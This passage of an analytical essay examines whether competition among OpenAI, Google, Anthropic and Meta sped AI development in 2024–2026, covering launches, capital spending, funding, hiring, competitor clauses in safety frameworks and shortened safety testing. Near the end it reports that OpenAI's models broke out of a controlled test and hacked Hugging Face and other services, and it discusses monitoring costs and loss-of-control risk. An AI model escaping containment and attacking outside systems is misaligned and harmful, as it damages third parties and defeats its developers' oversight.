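Google changed its pace in 2026 more openly than any of its rivals. Pichai had said that the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June, but Google still had not released it in early September, Fortune (2026) reported. Meanwhile, Google had released four of its smaller, cheaper Flash models in 106 days. The latest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth on a well-known index of model quality. Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3 passed every Google model on that index the same week, and Meta's chief AI officer wrote "gemini who?" on X.

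In July Google had said that it would release new models and updates almost monthly, and that Gemini 4 was in pretraining. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* interprets the schedule as an attempt to counter the rapid releases of OpenAI and Anthropic. The motive is an analyst's inference, but the change of plan is public and the timing is consistent with that inference, since Anthropic had already released six main models that year.

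Google then released four models in seven weeks, faster than its new schedule required: Gemini 4 Argon to selected users on 30 September, Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the index, wrote in the heading of its note on Neon that Google was continuing to speed up its releases.

Google based Carbon on Argon, a new model, and adapted both Hydrogen and Neon from Carbon, so the four launches took less work than four new models would have. In earlier years, Google might have saved these improvements for one or two larger releases. Frequent launches get each improvement to customers sooner and stop a rival from holding the top of a ranking for long, so the new schedule may well be a reaction to competitors. The schedule is much weaker evidence that competitors led Google to train Gemini 4 any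 faster.

Shared launch dates are also weaker evidence that one company reacted to another when companies launch more often. The expected number of shared days is proportional to one company's launch count multiplied by the other's, so if both companies double their launches, it quadruples. Four models in seven weeks is a rate of about 30 a year. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all kept up that rate, they would share about 11 launch days a year by chance.

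## Money, computing capacity and staff

If rivalry has a lasting effect on the speed of AI development, beyond shifting launch dates, it is probably because it makes companies spend more than they otherwise would. Their spending has risen steeply since ChatGPT's release. But customers have also wanted more computing capacity than the companies could supply, and that demand alone would have justified much of the increase.

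### What the four largest spenders have spent

Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own many of the data centres in which frontier companies train and run their models. The table gives their capital expenditure in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, planned in January | 2026, planned in October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
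| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 140 or more | 170 |
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 131 | 200 | 220 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 154 | 250 | 412 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The figures up to 2025 come from the companies' own accounts, such as the annual filing in which Alphabet reported spending $91.4 billion in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected the plans for 2026 and estimated Microsoft's for January. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its earlier figures are the sums of its quarterly figures for each calendar year. The companies also account for leases differently, so small differences between their figures are meaningless.

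Together, the four companies spent 62% more in 2024 than in 2023 and 65% more in 2025. If they keep to their October plans, they will spend about 77% more in 2026. Fitzgerald expects the total to reach about $1 trillion in 2027, unless the industry slows down.

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta can no longer easily pay for their capital expenditure out of what their businesses earn. Alphabet's capital expenditure took 32% of the cash from its operations in 2023, 56% in 2025 and 121% in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion that quarter and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, although it had spent $46 billion buying back shares the year before. Amazon had $11.2 billion of cash left after its investments in 2025, but by the middle of 2026 this yearly figure was negative. Meta borrowed $24.9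 billion in the second quarter.

### The danger of spending too little

In July 2024, when an analyst asked about Alphabet's AI budget, Sundar Pichai said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He did not name a rival. He reasoned that Google could use any spare infrastructure for its other products. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument on a podcast in September 2025. He conceded that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he thought building too slowly was the greater risk. Meta would be unprepared, he said, if it planned for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in five years and it arrived in three.

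In October 2026, Amazon's Andy Jassy called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said he thought Amazon's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years, according to Fitzgerald.

None of the three named a competitor as the reason for the budget, but each argument depends partly on having competitors. If Amazon were the only company selling computing capacity and built too little, its customers would have to wait, and it would lose some income until it caught up. Because Microsoft and Google also sell capacity, those customers can sign with them instead and may stay for years. Customer demand still determines how much capacity a company can sell, but rivals increase the income it loses by building too late. An executive can therefore sincerely give demand as the reason for a budget that would have been smaller or spent more slowly without rivals.

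### The case for demand

There is strong evidence that customers wanted the capacity. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because it needed the capacity for existing subscribers who were using its new Astra models. Cheaper plans stayed open. A company that turns away customers willing to pay $200 a month has an obvious reason to build more capacity, whatever its competitors are doing.

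Companies that rent out computing capacity also reported rapid growth. Amazon reported in *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* that its cloud business grew by 36.7% in the second quarter of 2026, the fastest in 18 quarters. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48% in the third quarter. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) described demand in the October results as hot and the spending as "monstrous". Anthropic, which rents most of its capacity, said in April 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

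Companies also had a technical reason to spend. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls predictably as developers use more computation to train it. Error was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the computation cut it by about 11%. Such reductions had brought large gains in what models could do, and a company could estimate the benefit of a bigger training run before paying for it. A company with no rivals would also have had reason to train bigger models, though perhaps not so soon.

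In Richardson's terms, all this is a large internal push combined with low drag, so spending could have grown very fast even without rivalry.

OpenAI uses its chips both to serve customers and to train new models, and it can move some of them between the two uses. It ran short of capacity for subscribers partly because it was also training models, so the shortage was not purely a sign of customer demand. OpenAI may have been reluctant to cut back on training because competitors were training their own models.

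Customer demand is also hard to separate from rivalry because some of the biggest customers are frontier companies. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that it had $625 billion of signed business still to deliver, and that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of it. Anthropic rents capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When Microsoft builds a data centre to fill an order from OpenAI, it counts the order as demand. But if OpenAI placed part of that order to stay ahead of Google or Anthropic, rivalry is also a cause of the spending. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how large that part is.

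### What would tell a reaction from demand

If companies react to one another's budgets, a large increase at one should lead the others to raise theirs soon afterwards, even if their own orders have not changed. If they are responding to demand, each should raise its budget when its own orders grow, and a company with weaker orders should let the others outspend it. The companies publish their results within a few days of each other, four times a year, and each has usually settled its plan before it hears the others'. Raises in the same week are therefore weak evidence of a reaction, which would appear a quarter or more later.

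All four companies raised their 2026 plans between January and July, by about $90 billion in total. If each had then reacted to the others, another round of increases should have followed in October. Instead, Alphabet and Amazon left their plans unchanged, Meta raised only the bottom of its range, and Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. This is only weak evidence that the companies were not reacting to each other, because by October it was too late to order much for delivery in 2026. Fitzgerald quotes early statements that spending will "increase significantly" or be "meaningfully more" in 2027, so any reaction to July's increases may show up in the 2027 budgets.

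Microsoft's and Alphabet's spending is also evidence against a strong competitive reaction. Microsoft spent about $27 billion more than Alphabet in 2025, but its October plan for 2026 is about $30 billion smaller than Alphabet's. Alphabet plans to spend more than double what it spent the year before, while Microsoft plans a 44% increase. Late deliveries explain only a small part of this reversal. A company determined to match its rival's spending is unlikely to have allowed it, unless it could not get the chips and buildings.

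Customer demand explains Meta's spending less well than that of the other three companies. Meta earned almost 98% of its revenue from advertising in the second quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026), and it has no cloud business like Amazon's or Microsoft's. Yet its capital expenditure grew by 84% in 2025, faster than at any of the other three, and the company plans to almost double that spending in 2026. If customers renting capacity were driving the buildup, Meta's spending should have grown more slowly than Amazon's and Microsoft's.

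Meta can point to its own business to explain its spending. Its advertising revenue grew by 27% in that quarter, and Zuckerberg says AI is speeding up the business. In October 2025 the finance chief, Susan Li, said that the company's computing needs had grown "meaningfully" even since the previous quarter, according to PPC Land's *meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*. But Meta needs this much capacity because it wants to train models as good as OpenAI's and Google's, so its spending is more closely tied to rivalry than Amazon's is.

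Shareholder pressure, another possible internal driver of spending, was discouraging it by the autumn of 2026. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value after its October results, and Amazon's and Meta's shares also fell, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Advertising growth was slowing at Alphabet and Amazon, but neither company reduced its planned spending. Their managers evidently believed in the spending more than their investors did, perhaps because they were confident of future demand or because they feared falling behind.

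### How OpenAI and Anthropic raised money

OpenAI and Anthropic do not have a search engine or a shop to pay for their computing, so they have to raise money from investors. Their main private funding rounds from January 2025 to March 2026 were these:

| Date | Company | Amount raised | Value of the company afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
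| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion |

OpenAI announced most of its 2026 round on 27 February, fifteen days after Anthropic announced its own. OpenAI can't have arranged such a sum in two weeks, and the Wall Street Journal had reported in December that it was seeking as much as $100 billion, so the two companies were negotiating at the same time. The size of Anthropic's round suggests a competitive reaction more than the timing does, because the press reported a target of $10 billion in early January and Anthropic raised three times that. Anthropic may have asked for more because OpenAI was about to raise so much, but investors may also have offered more as Anthropic's revenue grew.

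Some of the largest investors backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon, long one of Anthropic's main backers, promised up to $50 billion in OpenAI's 2026 funding round. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner since 2019, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. These three investors sell chips or computing capacity, so part of what they invest comes back to them as orders. They benefit if both AI companies expand, regardless of which one wins. Their investments make a race easier to fund, though they are not competitive reactions.

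### The race to list shares

An initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells its shares on a stock exchange, can raise far more than a private round. In May 2026 many advisers expected OpenAI to start the formal process before Anthropic, and OpenAI had told some investors that it might list as early as September. But on 1 June Anthropic announced that it had filed confidentially with the American regulator, and OpenAI followed a week later. According to BNN Bloomberg, executives at both companies pressed their advisers for information about the other's plans, and some banks that worked for both set up internal barriers to stop leaks.

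An early listing offered an advantage because Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon, and Amazon keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats the $20 as a cost. OpenAI subtracts Microsoft's share first, so it would record $80 for a similar sale. Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes an analyst, Gil Luria, who thought the first company to list would set the agenda for how model developers report their finances. OpenAI's chief revenue officer had already told staff in April that the company considered Anthropic's figures inflated.

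OpenAI's filing looks like only a small reaction to Anthropic's. A company needs months to prepare audited accounts and legal documents, so OpenAI must have had them almost ready when Anthropic filed. It may have brought the filing forward by a few days or weeks, or kept to its own timetable for a September listing.

OpenAI's next steps make a strong reaction less likely, because a company that cared above all about beating Anthropic to the stock market would have hurried to list. 梁 reports that in mid-September Altman told Fortune a listing would be badly timed while worries about AI safety were growing, and that his finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect it in 2027. OpenAI still needed money. The Japanese investment group SoftBank paid in another $10 billion on 1 October, bringing its total investment to $64.6 billion, and OpenAI was looking for at least $30 billion more to replace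 what the listing would have raised.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its November offering, up from the 825 million it had planned to sell at $70 to $78, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). The shares began trading on 19 November. The offering raised $81 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, slightly more than the valuation OpenAI was seeking from private investors. It beat the $75 billion record that SpaceX, the owner of xAI, had set in June, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported.

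Existing shareholders sold some of the shares in Anthropic's IPO. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. That raised about $79 billion. A private sale at the same price raised another $26 billion, bringing the total to about $105 billion, or half of what the four big spenders together spend in a quarter.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on 30 November, the day the company announced that it would delay training its next model. This first reaction did not show the pressure to go faster that might be expected from outside shareholders. But share prices move for many reasons, so one day's trading shows only that the announcement did not drive investors away.

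### How one company's money puts pressure on another

Money raised by Anthropic indirectly takes resources from OpenAI, because both companies need things that suppliers cannot quickly produce more of. Suppose chipmakers can deliver 100 units this year, and two companies order 50 each. One of them then raises money and orders 100. If the chipmakers divide their output in proportion to orders, that company gets 67 units and its rival gets 33. The rival has to order 100 as well to get back to 50. Orders have then doubled without giving either company more chips than before, and this can happen even if neither cares about the other's models.

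In practice, suppliers ask for deposits and binding contracts, which discourages companies from ordering more than they can use. The contracts also lock up supply years ahead, which gives other buyers a reason to sign early. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for the year, according to Fitzgerald. Over several years, large orders also persuade suppliers to build more factories, so the pressure to order does eventually increase computing capacity.

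Electricity is a similar constraint, because a large new connection to the grid can take years. xAI avoided the wait in 2024 by putting a data centre in a disused factory in Memphis and running it partly on gas turbines brought to the site. Nvidia said xAI built the data centre, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days. xAI then doubled the number of chips in about three months. It had started well behind OpenAI and Google and was plainly trying to catch up.

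That September, The Information reported that Altman had told Microsoft executives he was worried that xAI would soon have more computing power than OpenAI. In the following months, OpenAI looked beyond Microsoft for capacity. Altman's private complaint is good evidence that competition with xAI was a motive, but the search had other causes. OpenAI had already arranged to use capacity from Oracle in June, and Microsoft was struggling to keep up with OpenAI's needs. The Memphis site probably made OpenAI more impatient without changing the direction of its plans.

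### Staff

Experienced AI researchers are scarcer than chips, and companies can hire them from each other. In the summer of 2025, a few months after the disappointing launch of Llama 4, Zuckerberg set up a new laboratory at Meta and personally recruited people from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere. Altman said in June that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed how common such offers were. Within weeks, several OpenAI researchers accepted jobs at Meta.

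OpenAI's response passes all four tests. In a late-June message to staff, published by WIRED, its research chief, Mark Chen, wrote that he felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something, and that the company was "recalibrating comp", meaning pay. In August, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving about 1,000 employees special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars. The bonuses came after Meta's offers, departed from the existing pay plan and followed a private message that gave the reason. OpenAI would probably have raised pay eventually as it grew more valuable, but not for so many people that August.

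The effect on the pace of AI development is harder to judge. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta strengthens Meta but weakens OpenAI, and may lose months of work during the move. Higher pay mostly transfers money from companies to researchers, although it may attract more people into the field over time. Meta warned in October 2025 that pay, particularly for the AI specialists it had just hired, would be the second-largest source of its rising costs in 2026, according to The Republic's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025).

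Hiring also affects how many chips a company buys, because researchers want to work where they can run large experiments. Zuckerberg said in the summer of 2025 that recruits were asking him for as few people to manage and as many chips as possible. That July he promised the new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute and by far the greatest compute per researcher". To keep a promise like this, a company must buy more chips whenever its rivals do, whereas it can meet its customers' demand without knowing what its rivals own.

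## Safety rules that refer to rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published in advance some of the ways they may react to rivals on safety. Outsiders usually have to work out a company's reactions afterwards, from dates, leaks and accounts. The three companies described theirs in their safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangers a company tests its models for and what it does when a model reaches a set level of capability. Each company has left itself room to do less if a competitor does less. But the companies have also copied good practices from one another's frameworks, so rivalry seems to have both raised and lowered safety standards.

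### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. For each, OpenAI rates a model High if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and Critical if it opens a new route, for instance by helping an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

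Under the heading "Marginal risk", if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that type of danger. It must first rigorously confirm what the other company has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's.

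The reasoning is sound for deliberate misuse. A terrorist needs only one helpful model, so if an unprotected one is already available, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same questions, and it frustrates honest biologists. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a model that might act against its developer's wishes is no less risky when a rival's model is risky too. OpenAI's clause still covers AI that speeds up AI research, and the framework lists loss of human control among the dangers of such AI. The condition about overall risk may rule out using the clause there, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

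The condition about staying ahead of the other company limits how far standards could fall. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 2. OpenAI could go down to 3, and so could every other company with the same clause. None could go below 2, so they could not keep undercutting one another indefinitely. But the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for the rest.

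OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its safety advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from similar models that other companies have already released. OpenAI does not have to announce that this affected a decision, so a lack of announcements is poor evidence that rivals' behaviour has had no effect.

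Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one, although it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". This comparison makes the change look larger than it was, because the old ratings in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measured the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new ones describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds any. OpenAI seems not to have replaced the framework since. In May 2026 it called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, in a separate document on its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026).

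### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic made a stricter promise in its original Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company set capability levels, listed the protections each level would require, and committed to pausing development if it could not provide them. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. It has revised the new policy several times, most recently, it seems, in July.

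The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem". If one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations on its own. In a statement to Business Insider relayed by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

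An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in different competitive situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All close competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall standard, and delay until it does |
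| The race is close and at least one competitor has weak measures | No commitment to delay |
| A competitor has a better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's own table does not include the third row, which follows from the gap between the others. That row describes what most people mean when they talk about an AI race. The commitment in the second row applies only if every company that has a comparable model, or is about to have one, has strong measures, so one careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. The first two rows also apply only to extremely capable models, meaning ones that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that help to double the pace of AI progress. In April Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other circumstances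 too, and it writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so, but it does not promise to.

This is one of the industry's best-documented changes of plan, because the old promise, the new one and a motive are all in writing. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it was reacting to what McNamara called potential actions. The staff member who led the rewrite had also been pushing for it for about a year, and felt that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety efforts. Without competitors, Anthropic might well have loosened those requirements anyway, but it would have had much less reason to give up the pause, since it would have lost time and revenue but not its place in the industry.

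### Who wrote such a clause first

Anthropic had written a similar clause six months before OpenAI's, which attracted more attention. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. The company later described its old policy, not quite accurately, as a promise made "without regard to" what other developers did.

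Google DeepMind was next, warning in February 2025 that its adoption of its safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) no longer has that warning in its overview, but it still describes some protections as effective only if every relevant company provides them.

Google treats rivals' safeguards as one factor in its ordinary decisions about misuse, rather than having a special clause for a careless rival. It reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are equally capable and have few protections. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't promise to announce such a judgement or to stay stricter than the rival. But Google doesn't list rivals' safeguards as a factor in deciding whether to release models that could speed up AI research or escape human control. Its approach reflects the difference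 between misuse and loss of control better than OpenAI's clause does.

Google's rule on theft is more troubling. Under it, Google may consider its protection of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every company used the others as its standard, none would have to improve, however easy the weights were to steal.

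### Months of testing become days

None of these clauses covers how long a company should test a model, although a launch date puts more direct pressure on testing than on anything else in the frameworks. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the day before Google's developer conference in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the safety team had compressed its tests into one week, and that OpenAI had invited staff to celebrate the launch before the tests began. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

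The Wall Street Journal supplied a motive in September 2024. According to its sources, staff had nine days for the tests because executives wanted to launch before Google's event and draw attention away from it. They worked 20-hour days and had no time to check their results. A later analysis reportedly found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's published assessment in August rated the model's persuasiveness as medium, which its rules allowed, so more time might not have prevented the launch. Still, this is the clearest evidence that a rival's calendar shortened a safety test. (OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework the following April because it did not fit the definition of severe harm.)

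On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's work, that staff and outside testers now had days to assess a new model instead of months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for o3. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors.

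OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the paper that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". In the framework it published four days later, OpenAI said that new training methods let it release better models more often, so it would run automated tests on every major model and call in experts for slower "deep dives" when the results left doubts.

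Both accounts can be true. Automation can cut a week-long test to an afternoon, and a small update to a familiar model needs less scrutiny than a new model. But automated tests mostly look for dangers that someone has already thought of, whereas the GPT-4 tester was describing unexpected ones, which take time to find. OpenAI's argument is also consistent with a cause inside the company. A company that can build a better model every few months will want to release it whether or not Google is about to do the same, and will have to fit testing between launches. Rivalry was clearly one cause of the short test in 2024, but how much it contributed to the general shortening of tests is unknown.

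Anthropic faced a similar problem in 2024. Its schedule of a full model assessment every three months had led its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness, so it extended the interval to six months.

### How the frameworks spread

The frameworks themselves are the best candidate for a reaction that raised standards. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023) introduced a trial version of its own on 18 December, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. In its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later counted twelve developers with such a policy, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

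The order of events fits a reaction to Anthropic, and three months is long enough to write a policy, but governments were also asking for these policies. In the autumn of 2023, Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the following February. Google DeepMind released the first version of its framework four days before the Seoul summit, and Meta released its own a week before the February deadline. METR, under an earlier name, had advised Anthropic on its policy and was urging every developer to write one. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach objects more generally that shared regulatory pressure could explain why the companies' frameworks look alike.

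Some of the details can only have come from competitors. In two footnotes in 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. These footnotes are good evidence of influence, since a company gains little by crediting a rival. Anthropic probably led OpenAI to adopt its framework earlier and shaped its contents, while governments did more to spread such frameworks to the rest of the industry.

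### Anthropic's argument and its critics

Dario Amodei calls this influence a "race to the top". In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that a company can "raise the bar for the entire industry" by showing how to build AI responsibly. He added that the effect is much stronger if the company is at the frontier. Rivals can dismiss a cautious company with a weak model, but they can't as easily call a safeguard impractical when a leading product already has it. Customers and recruits can then ask other companies for the same safeguard, and lawmakers can require it.

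Amodei also listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money, including its support for California's AI safety law and its strict biological safeguards. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he said the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. These costs are some evidence that he was sincere, but not that rivals followed Anthropic, which the argument requires.

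Anthropic must also spend and build as fast as its rivals to stay at the frontier, which puts pressure on them. OpenAI reorganised its priorities in March 2026 because of Claude Code, and Google set up its strike team a month later. The evidence that Anthropic's products made its rivals hurry is at least as good as the evidence that its policies made them careful.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* turned this objection into an accusation on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised it. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86*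 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories included people who want AI development to stop and others who want it to go as fast as possible.

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, in February dropped its commitment to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The second charge is accurate. The statement also claims that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, but Anthropic (2026) announced and explained the February change the same day. The claim fits an earlier change better. On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company recorded this in its list of revisions and argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly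 affected the risk.

The lobbying charge is harder to settle. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger California law than the one that passed. But the company later gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden many state laws, and Mowshowitz thought the draft wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, though that doesn't affect whether the charges are true.

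Anthropic had answered similar criticism before the statement appeared. In September, after a researcher resigned in protest, it said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). In October, Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and conceded the company had handled some other matters badly, including the draft bill. Neither answer addresses the claim that Anthropic speeds up the race it warns about. Amodei thinks it is better to have a safer company at the front than to leave the front to others, since several companies can now build powerful models.

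The day after the statement, Nate Soares, a signatory, replied to that argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He isn't sure what a company should do if it believes it can build a dangerous technology more safely than its competitors. But he argues that a company that takes on the task has an even greater duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances that force the choice. On this view, a record of better safeguards would not be enough.

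### Which standards rose and which fell

Standards for what companies measure and disclose have risen. No company had a safety framework in 2022, but a dozen did by 2025. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and plans to have outsiders review them. Google DeepMind added lower warning thresholds in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* described the update as an improvement but found that the company still relied on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

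Companies have weakened safety standards that could force them to wait. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, OpenAI made its safeguards partly dependent on those of other companies, and testers lost most of their time for testing. Both OpenAI and Anthropic still held models back or delayed training in 2026, but they did so voluntarily and could choose not to in future.

The difference probably arises because a company can copy a rival's report or test without falling behind, and may look careless if it doesn't, whereas a company that pauses alone falls further behind every week. Anthropic's rules make the same distinction. They commit the company to trying to match a competitor's better safety measure only if the measure costs about the same or less, and even then they don't necessarily commit it to delaying a model. Laws have so far mostly strengthened the practices that slow companies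 least. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but each company still decides what would make it pause.

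## The slowdowns of August to December 2026

Between August and December 2026, OpenAI twice stopped part of its training and dropped a model it had planned to release, and Anthropic postponed work on its next model. If companies react when a rival moves fast, they might also react when it holds back, and these months are the best chance so far to find out.

Richardson's equations predict that a slowdown at one company would also slow its rival, because the reaction term works in both directions. Suppose companies A and B each have a push of 1, a drag of 1 and a reaction of 0.5, so that both settle at a speed of 2. If an accident frightens B and halves its push, B falls to about 1.3 and A to about 1.7, although A's own push and drag haven't changed. A real company could instead speed up to win customers from a rival that has paused.

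### OpenAI's first pause

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that OpenAI has not named. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the hack as one of two events behind the company's two-week training pause. The other concerned Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the hack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, so in pausing, the company was partly following a rule it had written long before.

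OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's slowdown. Right after the hack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold without giving a start date. Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued. Many jobs involving Astra stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

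The new monitoring may slow OpenAI down more than the pause did. The company estimates that its monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, 20 of every 120 units of capacity then go to monitoring, so OpenAI can do one sixth less monitored work. Over twelve weeks, that loss equals a two-week stop, and it continues for as long as the monitors run.

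OpenAI slowed down first, so it can't have been reacting to a rival's pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking. OpenAI's 18 August post mentions the hack, the results on Astra and rapid progress in the company's own research, but no competitor. OpenAI hoped others would join in. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pacing across companies and countries.

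Google, Anthropic and Meta all released models between mid-August and early September. There is no public record of a similar pause in August at any of them, at SpaceXAI or at any Chinese company. OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning about the model's hacking ability. It had not announced a launch date before the warning, so outsiders cannot tell how much the warning delayed the release.

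### Calls to slow down in September

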